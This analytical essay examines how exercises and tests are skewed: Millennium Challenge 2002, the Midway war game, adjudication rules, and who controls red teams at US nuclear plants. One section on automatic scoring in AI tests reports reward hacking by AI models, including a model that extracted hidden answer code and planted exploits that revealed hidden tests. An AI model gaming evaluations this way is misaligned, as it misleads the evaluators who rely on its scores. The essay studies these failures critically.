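Kernan began by distinguishing an exercise from an experiment, much as the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory does. He argued that experimenters must sometimes create a situation that play would not have reached in time. His example was a raid that they forced on the blue commander before he was ready. They cared less about whether the raid succeeded than about how fast the headquarters could gather intelligence, decide and pass on orders, and staging a problem is a reasonable way to measure that speed.

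Congress had required both live forces and simulation, and the live forces were scarce because of the war in Afghanistan and air patrols over the United States. The command had about 17 days in all and the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. Paratroopers on loan could not wait while a simulation was paused or restarted. General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the same argument for refloating the ships. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a critical blog essay on the affair, accepts that argument and quotes him asking whether a player killed on the first day should sit idle for the next 13 or come back and give the experimenters 13 more days of work.

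The schedule also gave Kernan a reason to refuse the chemical attack. A real commander who found the landing area contaminated would wait for the agent to disperse or land somewhere else. The training areas offered no alternative site, and the aircraft would be gone before the wait was over, so the attack would have cancelled the exercise landing even though it need not have stopped a real one. Kernan added that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things". If red was exploiting the aircraft timetable, its success would be poor evidence of what a real enemy could do. Van Riper wrote in his report that he had no access to blue's information during play, although the schedule of a public event of this size may have been easy to guess.

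This last defence would be stronger if it had been the reason given at the time. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, said at the same briefing that chemical weapons made no sense for the persona. With the worry about classified responses, that makes three reasons for the prohibition. They are compatible, but outsiders can't tell which was decisive.

Kernan also pointed out that Van Riper had looked only at red's side of the event and so had not seen many of the constraints. This is fair, and it explains some of the anger. But the 36 hours of aircraft time was a predictable constraint, and control still left it to be settled in the middle of play. Control could have announced in July that the landing zone was closed to chemical weapons during those hours, and red could have planned its campaign around the ban.

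The larger weakness is in calling the event an experiment. A staged raid can show how fast a staff plans, but not that the plan would have beaten a determined enemy, which was the command's own hypothesis. The blog essay reaches a similar view by different reasoning. The event mixed experiment and exercise, and Kernan said that controllers interfere in both, so the label doesn't decide the matter. The important questions are whether the interference was justified and whether the event could still meet its objectives.

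### How much red's victory proves

Kernan's account of the sunken fleet deserves attention from Van Riper's admirers as well as his critics. Live amphibious ships took part in the landings and had to keep to fixed lanes near the coast because of commercial shipping. The simulation moved the rest of the fleet to match them, which suddenly put ships that would normally fight from beyond the horizon within sight of the shore. The controllers had not realized this would happen. Kernan said Van Riper attacked at about that time.

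The second fault was in the ships' self-defence systems. The naval model had been built for the open sea, and in a Gulf full of airliners and merchant ships the simulated defences began firing at civilian traffic, so control switched that part of the model off. It isn't clear whether red's expert had corrected for the same fault, because his recount allowed only for missiles launched from the air, while Kernan's explanation covers the ships' defences more broadly. The recount also couldn't adjust for the ships' position. The 19 ships counted as sunk, or 16, were therefore in a place their navy would not have chosen and lacked some of the defences it would have used.

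A reporter asked whether the Navy had not wanted to test itself in crowded coastal waters. Cash did not think so, but he described a failure that the faults in the model do not explain. The new intelligence method was meant to warn the headquarters, and it did not. Cash could see both sides' plans and watched the blue staff miss the coming strike, while their commander, who talked constantly with other commanders, sensed it. Warning signs were available, including an intelligence summary dated 15 July, quoted by Van Riper, that describes red training for a near-simultaneous missile strike on a valuable American ship. Eleven days later, red rehearsed in the open.

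This is the soundest result of the first battle, because both sides agree on it and it doesn't depend on how many missiles got through or how far the ships stood from the beach. A sponsor that discarded the whole battle because of the modelling faults would lose this finding too, but the command kept it. Kernan told reporters that neither operational net assessment nor effects-based operations was ready to go forward, so he could recommend only two of the four main concepts.

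### What outsiders heard, and when

In September 2002 Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome, saying "We did not preconceive anything." The command's 752-page final report contradicts him and supports the red commander, whom the organisers had overruled. Zenko quotes it as saying that red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this "ensured a blue team operational victory". The report also acknowledges that the changed rules of engagement may have given blue an advantage.

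Yet the summary of the same report, which the Hoover Institution reproduces in its wargaming collection, calls the event "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Someone who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect that the ending was scripted. Jones adds that the report describes the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful".

Few outsiders could have read either part for years. Zenko dates the report's release to 2010 in one passage, but in another says that the public waited ten years, which would make it 2012, the date Jones gives. In October 2002, the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) relied on leaks because the Defense Department had not officially released details of the game. Van Riper's report took longer to come out. Jones requested it in 2013, and the National Security Archive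 (2024), where he then worked, records that five agencies reviewed it before the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later. Many participants had seen the game as a rehearsal for the war in Iraq, which the United States had fought long before that release.

### A test for a legitimate reset

Refloating the ships is the most famous of control's interventions, and it is also one of the easiest to defend. As with the revived supply convoy, whatever follows a reset is a new trial. This does no harm to the evidence as long as the organisers keep it apart from the first, which requires four things:

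1. The first outcome stands as a finding. Control may correct it for a fault in the model, but not because the result is inconvenient.
2. Control records its reason when it acts, along with who gave the order.
3. The new run has its own label and its own result, and the report says what control restored.
4. Nobody credits the tested idea with a later success against the enemy unless the red team was again free to oppose it.

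The first condition applies because restoring a ship doesn't change how it was lost. The second protects the organisers as much as their critics, since a reason written down that afternoon is more credible than one offered to reporters seven weeks later. The third keeps organisers from reporting a defeat and a later victory as a single blue win. The fourth is needed because an honest label doesn't make the second run a fair contest, since control could still have told red to lose it.

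The fourth condition applies only to claims about beating an opponent. During Millennium Challenge the blue commander flew in a C-17 from Norfolk to join the command ship Coronado, and he stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders except for about 15 minutes during the changeover. Kernan wanted to buy that communications system at once. The exercise is good evidence that the system connects people, even though the enemy was scripted, but it doesn't show whether the system would work while an enemy was trying to jam it.

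Millennium Challenge only partly meets the first condition. Kernan and Cash publicly admitted that the fleet had been sunk and discussed what they had learned from it, but control replaced the expert's figure for losses with its own figure of four ships, chosen to suit the schedule. Control gave reasons at the time, many in dated messages, although its reasons concerning the chemical weapons changed. It did not treat the play after the refloating as a separate trial, which was a missed opportunity because Zenko reports that Bell's headquarters learned from the first strike and fought off later attacks. Fighting off any of those attacks before 29 July, while Van Riper still commanded, would be real but limited evidence that blue could adapt.

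The event does worst on the fourth condition. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* quotes William Hobbins, who led the air and space component, as saying that stealth aircraft had managed to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. He did not say which strikes he meant. If they included those that followed the messages of 29 July, the defenders had orders to reveal themselves and accept the hits.

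Cash told reporters that operational net assessment had helped blue to identify key individuals, and that removing them had deprived the rogue general of much of his support. Van Riper's report describes a special-forces operation that the blue commander praised on 1 August as a sign of the method's value. The information behind it had come directly from a cell inside control, and the staff later "reversed-engineered" the operation to connect it to the method's database. Cash may have meant other raids, but readers would still need to know whether blue had found each target or control had supplied it.

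Van Riper's verdict that the event counts only as training is therefore slightly too broad. It leaves out the communications tools, and he acknowledged that his team couldn't observe many of the technical initiatives. He also undervalues his own first strike, which exposed a real failure of warning. But his verdict is hard to dispute on the question of whether the new concepts could defeat a determined enemy, because the command itself described the ending as scripted in its report.

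The test also helps with a smaller dispute, over Green Dagger, an exercise in the Californian desert in autumn 2021. British newspapers reported that Royal Marines had beaten their American opponents so badly that the Americans asked for a reset. The US Marine Corps rejected the story and said that no one kept score or declared winners in the exercise. Trainers often start a new situation when one side has won decisively, so a reset would not have been a scandal. But if the organisers kept no score, there is no first outcome on record, and the newspapers' claim of a British victory is as hard to check as the American denial. To settle the dispute, a reviewer would need the exercise log for those days, showing whether controllers stopped play, what losses they restored and who asked for the reset.

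## Adjudication: who decides what happened

The dispute in Millennium Challenge over how many ships red had sunk was about adjudication. Adjudicators can change an exercise's outcome without restricting the red team. Even if the attackers choose their own targets, methods and times, adjudicators can rule that the attacks missed.

### Rules, judgement and mixtures of the two

In rule-based adjudication, designers write rules before play for deciding the result of each kind of clash. An umpire looks up the chance of success for the weapon, range and target, then rolls dice or has a computer draw a random number. The Prussians tried to build rigid rules of this sort. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) recounts that other powers took up war gaming after Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870, and that looser methods relying on the game director's judgement then became more popular.

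A rule can be applied consistently and still be wrong. Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College gives an example in an essay appended to *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study of how professional war games fail. In a large game for war college students, a computer model, the Rand Strategic Assessment System, determined the outcome of clashes. The officers commanding blue's aircraft kept complaining about their results, and the staff eventually found that the model set the effectiveness of blue's tactical aircraft at only 25 per cent at night. Someone had apparently entered that figure before aircrews had infrared imaging and night-vision goggles, and no later update had corrected it. The error hurt blue and seems to have been unintentional, but a sponsor who wanted to skew a result could hide a number in the same place.

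Players can bend rules too. *Wargame Pathologies* describes a naval officer playing NAVTAG, a computer game the US Navy once used for training. He kept his radars off until the computer switched from two-minute to thirty-second turns, which meant that missiles were on their way. Then he turned on the radars and shot at the missiles. This gave his ships an excellent defence that they would not have had at sea.

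Umpire-based adjudication avoids some of these problems. Experienced people hear what each side is trying to do and decide the result from their own knowledge, so they can deal with a move that no designer foresaw. But it can be hard to find out why they decided as they did. Rubel writes that umpires often tell players what share of their force they have lost without explaining why, and may not know exactly why themselves. Players who press for details are told not to get "into the tactical weeds". An umpire can also favour one side without inventing anything, by giving that side the benefit of every doubt.

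Mixed adjudication starts with a figure from a rule and lets an umpire change it. This is sensible when the rule misses something important, but an umpire may examine only the results that cause trouble. A reviewer can check for this by counting how many changes helped each side. If an umpire changed ten results and each change was equally likely to help either side, all ten would help blue only about once in a thousand exercises. Such a run could still be honest if the rules were unfair to blue, as the night-flying figure was, but the umpire should then be able to point to the faulty rule.

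### Twenty missiles and one hit

Suppose red fires 20 missiles at a group of ships. The published rules give each missile a 25 per cent chance of hitting, so red should expect five hits. The control team decides that one missile hit.

If each missile has a 25 per cent chance of hitting, independent of the others, the probability that all 20 miss is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. The probability of exactly one hit is 20 × 0.25 × 0.75¹⁹, or about 2.1 per cent, because any of the 20 could be the one that hits. So one hit or fewer should occur about 2.4 per cent of the time, or roughly once in 41 such salvoes.

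What an outsider can conclude from the figure depends on how control arrived at it. If an umpire rolled dice and recorded the rolls, red may have been unlucky, and an exercise with dozens of salvoes will probably produce a result like this somewhere. If control announced the figure without rolling, luck cannot explain it, and control needs to give a reason for the ruling.

A good explanation might be that blue launched decoys that halved each missile's chance of hitting to 12.5 per cent, in which case one hit or fewer would occur about 27 per cent of the time. An outsider can check whether blue's equipment list included decoys before the attack, whether blue launched them, and whether control applied the same penalty when blue fired at red ships with decoys.

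The missiles' results might also not be independent. If missiles hit 40 per cent of the time in good conditions and 10 per cent under heavy jamming, and the two conditions are equally common, the average is still 25 per cent. But if all 20 missiles face the same conditions, the chance of one hit or fewer is about 20 per cent. The 2.4 per cent figure is therefore a good reason to ask control for an explanation, but it is far from proof that control cheated.

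Without the table, outsiders would not know to question a report that 20 missiles scored one hit. They would take it as a sign that the ships' defences worked well. Knowing the odds also helps the players. *Wargame Pathologies* quotes Peter Perla, one of its co-authors, as observing that players more readily accept an unlikely outcome as "fortunes of war" if they know the range of outcomes and how likely each is. Otherwise they may suspect a plot by control.

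### The war game before Midway

The best-known dispute over a ruling concerns a Japanese game of May 1942. Admiral Yamamoto's staff had planned an operation to capture Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, and his senior commanders rehearsed it for four days aboard the battleship Yamato. Rear Admiral Ugaki, Yamamoto's chief of staff, ran the game and served as chief umpire. The player commanding the American side sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and announced nine hits, enough to sink the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which saved Akagi. Kaga stayed sunk in that game but reappeared in a later one about New Caledonia and Fiji. The fullest account cited here is the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), by its curator Rob Doane.

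A month later, American aircraft sank both carriers and two others, and the story became a standard warning about umpires who protect a plan. In *Shattered Sword*, a history the museum quotes, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully dismissed the whole exercise as "four days of scripted silliness".

Ugaki has a reasonable defence on the narrow question of the bombers. The attackers in the game were land-based bombers. In the real battle, B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of 600-pound bombs on the same carriers from high altitude without hitting any ships. Dive bombers did the damage. Nine hits by aircraft from Midway was therefore a poor forecast, and three was closer to the truth.

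The defence has two weaknesses. Ugaki could not have known in May how the B-17s would perform in June, although he might have known that high-level bombers struggled to hit moving ships. And the museum says he had different reasons, because he did not believe the Americans would be so aggressive and he trusted the carriers to defend themselves. Historians made the better argument later. A ruling can be right even if the umpire's reason for it is wrong, but an umpire who assumes the enemy lacks spirit will probably make the next ruling badly.

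A surprising result can come from chance or from a bad rule. The museum suggests that Ugaki could have seen the nine hits as very unlikely. But if the umpire simply took the total on two dice as the number of hits, nine or more would come up on 28 per cent of throws. The result would then have been ordinary, and the rule far too generous to bombers. In that case, the proper correction would have been to change the rule for every later attack by either side, because reducing one inconvenient result leaves the bad rule in place for the next clash.

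Kaga's return is easier to excuse. A reader's comment on *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a post on a naval gaming blog, credits the historian Alan Zimm with the argument that the later game was a chart exercise for a separate operation, and that there was little point in playing it without the carrier. The comment also concedes that if a fleet cannot carry out its next operation without Kaga, it has learned that losing Kaga would cancel the operation. The real losses at Midway did postpone and then cancel those South Pacific operations.

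Perla thought that critics should have worried less about a few altered die rolls and more about a question that the game raised and the staff ignored. *Japanese Midway Wargame* (Galarneau, 1991), a post to an online discussion group, reproduces the relevant passages of his book *The Art of Wargaming*. During the game, somebody asked what the carriers would do if American carriers appeared on their flank while their own aircraft were attacking Midway. Ugaki himself warned that the fleet must give this more thought, and in June it happened. The blog post disputes that the staff ignored the question, because the carrier commander, Admiral Nagumo, received orders after the game to keep half his torpedo bombers armed against ships. On that account, the staff did respond, though not well enough.

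Perla's argument works for the people aboard Yamato, who could learn from the question about the flank whatever the umpires decided about the bombers. But the game was testing the fleet's plan, and the fleet's own chief of staff had overruled the umpires. Someone ashore who heard only that the plan had succeeded in the game was relying on the rulings and could not tell that he had intervened.

The evidence for the episode is thin. The museum traces the story of the overruled hits to one eyewitness, Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded Akagi's air group and published a book on the battle with Okumiya Masatake in 1951. Fuchida wrote that Ugaki "frequently intervened to set aside rulings made by the umpires". Historians have since caught Fuchida in several errors, including a false claim that he attended the Japanese surrender. Accounts of the episode also differ. In the passage that Perla quotes from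 Fuchida and Okumiya, a later decision cancelled even the three remaining hits. In *H-006-1*, from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, the American player makes the same moves as the real American commander, and the umpire rules them "impossible". That ruling would be more serious than reducing the hits, because it would remove the ambush itself from the game. No record of the game survives to show which version is right.

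### Umpires as dominant players

In the Midway game, the umpires could at least roll dice against an estimate of how bombers perform. Many games concern events for which nobody has such an estimate. *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2013), published in the Naval War College Review, argues that the usual methods become unreliable when a game explores a new kind of problem, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict. They work better for teaching officers about situations the profession already understands.

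He gives two main causes. Game designers treat adjudicators as impartial controllers when they are dominant players, and designers make the players' decisions the main output of the game.

In an invented example, blue's hackers try to shut down red's railways during a crisis. With little history to consult, an umpire decides that the trains stop for two days. Red's leaders, believing that their army is stranded, threaten to use nuclear weapons. The exercise report describes how a crisis might escalate and carefully records what red's leaders were thinking. But the umpire's guess about the trains did as much to produce the threat as anything the players decided. A different umpire might have delayed the trains by only two hours, and the threat might never have come. A report that covers only the players' reasoning therefore omits a main cause of the threat.

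Replacing the umpire with a computer still leaves a guess, because a programmer must choose how long the trains stop. Staff who run games for the US Navy have argued in War on the Rocks that more technology does not necessarily bring more rigour.

*Wargame Pathologies* describes smaller versions of the same influence. Gamers call it a hand wave when an umpire lets something happen without checking whether it is possible. Rubel's example is a Marine brigade joining up with its stored equipment at sea, which nobody had shown it could do. He accepts hand waves in games about future equipment if someone keeps track of the assumptions. Schedules lead to other hand waves. A game that must end after three days often skips ahead to reach its later phases, and the umpires then assume what the players would have decided in between. Rubel says the game becomes a story told by the umpires, and that this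 is rarely, if ever, mentioned in reports.

He proposes that the game director make umpires note the major assumptions behind each ruling. An analyst who later finds that a victory depended on the brigade's meeting at sea can then decline to draw a conclusion from that victory. In the railway example, the umpire would write a single line giving two days and the reason for choosing them.

### Automatic scoring in AI tests

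Most large tests of AI systems use a program to adjudicate. It might check whether an agent sent an email that it should have refused to send, or whether a model's code passes a hidden set of tests. An automatic scorer applies the same rule to thousands of runs, and a superior can't pressure it to change a ruling. But it checks only what its author thought to check. A scorer that counts every reply containing an apology as a refusal will miss a model that apologises and then gives the forbidden instructions.

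AI systems can exploit such gaps much as the NAVTAG officer exploited the length of the turns. Testers call this reward hacking, meaning that the system gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the work the test was meant to measure. The research organisation METR has published some of the clearest examples. Its main test has no blue team defending against the model, but it shows how much a scoring rule can change a result.

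METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and compares its successes with the time skilled people need for the same work. It fits a curve to the results to estimate the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, known as the model's 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it combines automatic and human scoring. Each model attempts each task six times. Staff, language models and keyword searches flag runs that look like reward hacking. Several human reviewers then check these runs and decide the scores.

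This review can halve a result. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the time horizon of its model GPT-5.4 was first estimated at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and without those successes the estimate was about 6 hours.

The next case was harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it packed its intermediate submissions with exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

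| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Accurate only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done those tasks honestly |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks give a fair picture of the missing ones |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range | The model could have done those tasks honestly |

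The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, even though the model behaved identically in all three. Its rank among its rivals changes too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and behind Claude Mythos.

None of the three rules is simply correct. When a model steals the answer, the run doesn't show whether it could have found the answer itself, so scoring the run as a failure may understate its ability and scoring it as a success may overstate it. Leaving such runs out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about strong models. The best rule also depends on the claim being made. An employer who wants honest work has good reason to count a stolen answer as a failure, but someone who wants to know whether the model can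 break out of its limits would count the theft as a successful attack.

METR said it considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is about as reliable as those other sources, since the time horizon test contributed little to it. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have changed the result before any scoring began.

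Automatic scorers also make mistakes in the other direction. OpenAI warns of tests that reject a correct answer because it lacks a detail the instructions didn't require. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it changed or removed some because their descriptions were confusing, they were easy to reward-hack, or their scoring programs contained errors. Even an accurate scorer may measure too little. In separate work, METR found that AI agents scored substantially lower when it judged their output as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

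### Four remedies compared

**Publishing the rules beforehand** takes little effort and gives outsiders the most help in checking rulings. Published rules make it possible to challenge the ruling of one hit from 20 missiles. They also protect honest testers. METR's standard practice of counting cheating as failure predates its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, so nobody can reasonably accuse it of picking the rule after seeing the three answers. Players may learn enough from published rules to exploit a quirk, but organisers can instead deposit the detailed rules with an outsider before play and release them afterwards. Publication helps least with new problems, for which there may be no rule, but organisers can still name the person who will decide and the factors that person will consider.

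**Keeping the sponsor's preference from the umpires** helps to prevent bias where published rules still leave room for judgement. Ugaki was a very unsuitable umpire because he was chief of staff to the admiral whose plan he was judging. Umpires can seldom be kept fully ignorant, since most officers can guess that a navy wants its own fleet to survive, but organisers can still hide a good deal. They can describe a clash to an umpire as 20 missiles against six ships without saying which side fired, and they can withhold the timetable. An umpire in Millennium Challenge who did not know how many ships blue needed could not have worked backwards from that number. In an AI test, staff can remove the model's name before reviewers read a disputed run.

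**Using two independent scorers** shows where a result depends on who is judging. They must write down their decisions separately before discussing them, or the senior scorer will tend to prevail. The raw rate of agreement can mislead when successes are rare. If each scorer calls 10 per cent of attacks successful, they would agree 82 per cent of the time even if they chose at random, because both would usually say "failed". An agreement rate of 85 per cent would then be poor, and the report should list the disputed cases separately. Two scorers also share the assumptions of their profession. A second officer from Yamamoto's staff might have cut the nine hits to three just as quickly. And if people review only flagged runs, adding reviewers won't catch shortcuts in unflagged runs.

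**Letting red appeal** helps catch wrong rulings, because red players are the most likely to notice the ones that went against them. Players' complaints exposed the night-flying error in the Rand model, which the people running it had missed for years. Whoever hears an appeal should have no stake in keeping the exercise on schedule. When Van Riper protested in Millennium Challenge, he had to take his case to Kernan, who had troops and aircraft waiting. Appeals can slow play, and a stubborn red team may contest everything. To limit delays, the ruling can stand for the rest of the day's play while a separate panel considers a written appeal that evening. If the panel agrees with red, the clash need not be replayed, but the report must give its corrected result. Blue should have the same right to appeal, and a red-teamer whose attack on an AI model is marked as failed should be able to ask a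 person to review the run.

For most exercises, published rules should come first, because the other remedies are easier to use when there is a standard for judging rulings. Games about unfamiliar problems have to rely more on the umpires. For those games, it is worth hiring two umpires, having each decide the important clashes separately, and continuing the game from both rulings if they differ. In the railway example, one group of players would face a two-hour stoppage and another a two-day stoppage. If red's leaders threatened nuclear war only after the longer stoppage, the sponsor would know that the finding depended on an umpire's guess about how long the trains would be stopped.

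## The red team's independence and what the tested side knows beforehand

Suppose the fuel depot's commander gives up every chance to steer play. The attackers choose their own tactics, the exercise controllers don't interfere, and two umpires who have never met the commander rule on each clash. The guards could still win for reasons unrelated to the fence. The attackers might not try hard because the guards are colleagues or because the attackers' employer sells guard services. The guards might also know in advance which wall the attackers will climb.

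The red team's independence and the tested side's advance knowledge are separate problems, though people often treat them as one. Twelve raiders from a foreign army have no reason to go easy on the defenders, but they will still fail if a clerk leaves their route map in the guardroom. Keeping the map secret, in turn, does not make attackers try to win if they would rather lose.

### Who controls the red team

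A red team is independent if nobody with a stake in the result can make it attack more gently or more fiercely than it otherwise would. Independence depends on who holds several powers. Whoever selects the attackers can choose weak ones, and whoever pays them can decline to hire them again. Whoever briefs them decides how strong an enemy they represent and what they know about the site. Their commander decides how hard to press when an attack starts to succeed. Someone may also be able to dismiss the attackers, and whoever owns the findings decides who hears about them.

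Different bodies often hold these powers, so readers learn little from the label "independent" or "external" unless they also know who holds each one. At the depot, the attackers come from another regiment, but the brigade picked them, briefed them, gave them a map that left out the sensors, and kept their report.

### Mock attacks on American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial nuclear power plants and tests their guards with mock attacks, in which a team tries to reach and damage equipment that protects the reactor or its spent fuel. From 1991 to 2001 the NRC chose the targets, but each plant supplied the attackers, who were off-duty guards, guards from other plants, police officers or the plant's own managers. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, noted that some of these attackers could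 have a vested interest in losing. The guards had trained to defend a plant rather than attack one, and the managers had little training in either.

The plants also had up to 12 months' notice. There was a good reason for this, since each plant needed a second team of guards to protect the real reactor while the first team took part in the exercise. But many plants used the time to add guards, fences or firing positions. GAO went through the reports of all 80 evaluations and compared plants that had strengthened their defences, or given their guards extra training, with plants that had kept to their approved security plans:

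| Defence during the evaluation | Plants | Lost at least one mock attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened beyond the security plan | 45 | 10 (22 per cent) |
| As in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54 per cent) |

A plant could go back to its ordinary defences the day after an exercise, because the NRC could enforce only what was in the plan. When a plant strengthened its defences for the exercise and succeeded, the public therefore learned little about how well it was normally protected.

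The comparison is flawed because plants that prepared may have had better guards anyway, and because the reports were incomplete. They recorded extra guards in only 11 cases, but an NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used more guards than the plan required, by an average of 80 per cent. If the official was right, at most 28 of the 80 evaluations went ahead without extra guards, so at least 7 of the 35 plants in the lower row must have had some. If extra guards help, including those plants in the lower row would make the gap look smaller than it was.

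NRC (2003) objected that a draft of the review was unbalanced and overlooked changes made since September 2001. In November 2000 the agency had already stopped plants from adding guards and barriers for the evaluations, but it carried out only eight more before suspending the programme after the September 11 attacks. The Energy Department, which guards nuclear weapons sites, also gave up to a year's notice and let sites strengthen their defences, but it required them to keep the improvements afterwards and sent inspectors back to check.

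### The guard company that supplied the attackers

When the NRC redesigned the programme, its staff wanted a trained, permanent attack force. Industry representatives preferred the old arrangement because they feared that a single team would become so good at attacking plants that it exceeded the "design basis threat", the NRC's confidential specification of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The worry had some merit, since a team that attacks dozens of plants learns things few terrorists could know. But control can compensate for an expert team's skill by limiting its numbers and weapons, and it has no way to make an inexperienced team attack well.

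The commissioners let the industry provide the force. In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobbying body, hired the Wackenhut Corporation, a security company that already guarded about half the country's nuclear plants. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group known as POGO, called this "a blatant conflict of interest". The NRC's own inspector general investigated, and the resulting report, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), gives enough detail to show who held each power:

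| Power over the attackers | Who held it from 2004 |
|---|---|
| Selecting them | NEI chose Wackenhut, which recruited the team. About a third came from other security firms |
| Paying them | NEI, under a three-year contract |
| Briefing them | The NRC chose the targets and approved the attack plans that the team wrote |
| Commanding them | A Wackenhut vice-president who reported to the chief executive |
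| Dismissing them | NEI, at ten days' notice |
| Deciding and holding the result | NRC inspectors, who kept the details confidential |

NEI and Wackenhut promised that the head of the attack force would no longer report to the head of the guard division, that the team would include guards from all plants, and that nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked. NEI could check the last two promises against its lists of team members, but it had to take the word of Wackenhut's chief executive for the first. That promise gave the attack force only limited independence, because both divisions still answered to him. The promises were voluntary, and the NRC could not enforce them.

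The inspector general considered the steps reasonable but concluded that nobody could guarantee complete separation between Wackenhut's attackers and its guards. The NRC's role was a better safeguard. Its inspectors picked the targets and decided who had won, and its contractors followed the attackers throughout. The inspector general thought these measures were probably enough to detect irregularities. It would have been easier to notice an attacker who went off course than one who moved a little slowly. One commissioner observed, correctly, that the old system, in which plants attacked themselves, had deserved more suspicion, but this shows only that the new force was better than a very poor one.

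In June 2003 the Energy Department had offered in writing to supply an attack force, but the NRC's staff left the offer out of their list of options, and the commissioners never properly considered it. The offer might not have satisfied the critics, because the department would probably have hired the attackers from Wackenhut Services, a subsidiary of the same company, although one that guarded no commercial plants.

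In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress then made permanent an NRC requirement that each plant hold these exercises every three years (Congressional Research Service, 2006). It also told the NRC to "mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the results" of an exercise, as the agency "determines to be necessary and appropriate". Because the NRC has only to "mitigate" a conflict, it can allow one it considers manageable, and the rule doesn't bar a guard company from supplying attackers. Anyone relying on a plant's result in 2026 would therefore have to ask who supplies the attackers.

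The rule also doesn't specify who decides how strong the attackers should be, and even a fully independent attack force is limited to the weapons that decision allows. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) found that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft of the design basis threat after the industry objected to them. The NRC attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. The commissioners themselves removed two weapons that their threat analysts thought terrorists might plausibly use, because they held that private guards couldn't reasonably be expected to defend against everything. That can be a legitimate decision about who should pay for defence, but the commissioners had no written criteria for making it.

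### Influence without an order

A sponsor can influence a result without telling anyone what to find. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) describes three groups who can spoil a war game: the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. Most of his examples involve open demands. He once watched a superior and the sponsor's representative change a major game halfway through, over the director's objections. Results from before and after the change could not be compared, and the sponsor lost information the game was supposed to provide.

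Downes-Martin's account of why people give in also covers cases where nobody demands anything. He borrows three warning signs from David Goodstein's study of scientific fraud. The culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected to reproduce an experiment exactly. He thinks all three could apply to the people around any war game on an important question.

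At the depot, the commander has told everyone that the fence is excellent, and the major who runs the exercise hopes for a good report from the commander in the spring. The major could justify either closing the river for safety or keeping it open for realism with a rescue boat standing by, and might choose to close it. If the major made a dozen similar choices, each defensible and nearly all in the commander's favor, they would skew the result without any order for a reviewer to find.

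Before 2001, the NRC's exercises at nuclear plants never tested some of the abilities that its own specification gave the attackers. The official in charge told GAO that with those abilities the attackers would have won too often, and the programme might have been abolished. No law required the exercises at the time, and the plants took part by agreement, so the programme depended on the goodwill of the companies it was testing. The official was trying to save the exercises, and probably believed that a weak test was better than none. The 2005 law removed this particular pressure by making the exercises compulsory.

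Subordinates can also guess wrongly about what a sponsor wants. A sponsor's staff once gave Downes-Martin the top objective for a game and saw no need for him to meet their boss. He insisted on a meeting, and the sponsor flatly contradicted the staff. He now recommends asking every sponsor in person what they want, why they want it, why they don't already have it, and when they will leave their post. The third question tends to uncover earlier failures and institutional pressures. The director then writes down the objectives in one to three pages for the sponsor to correct or sign. Outsiders can use that document to check whether the final report addresses the objectives the sponsor signed.

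If the director's superiors order a change during play, Downes-Martin wants the game report to record who asked for it and what effect it had. Such a record works for orders but not for the major's dozen small choices. To prevent those, he would remove the director's motive by keeping the game's funding out of the sponsor's control and making sure the director's career doesn't depend on the outcome. Few organisations can fully manage the second part. An easier additional step is to have someone outside the command review the design choices before play and check whether they all favour the same outcome.

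### When the red team gains from alarm

Some red teams benefit from winning. A consultant who sells alarm systems has an interest in getting past the old ones, and a research group may attract more donations if its findings are frightening. When an NRC division director heard that Wackenhut would supply the attackers, he asked whether it might be more aggressive at sites its competitors guarded. Wackenhut could thus have had a reason to go easy at the half of the plants it guarded and press hard at the rest.

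The NRC could have looked for bias by comparing how often the attackers won at each kind of site. A difference would not have proved bias, since some firms may train better guards, but inspectors could have used it to decide where to look. Outsiders couldn't make the comparison because the NRC kept the results confidential.

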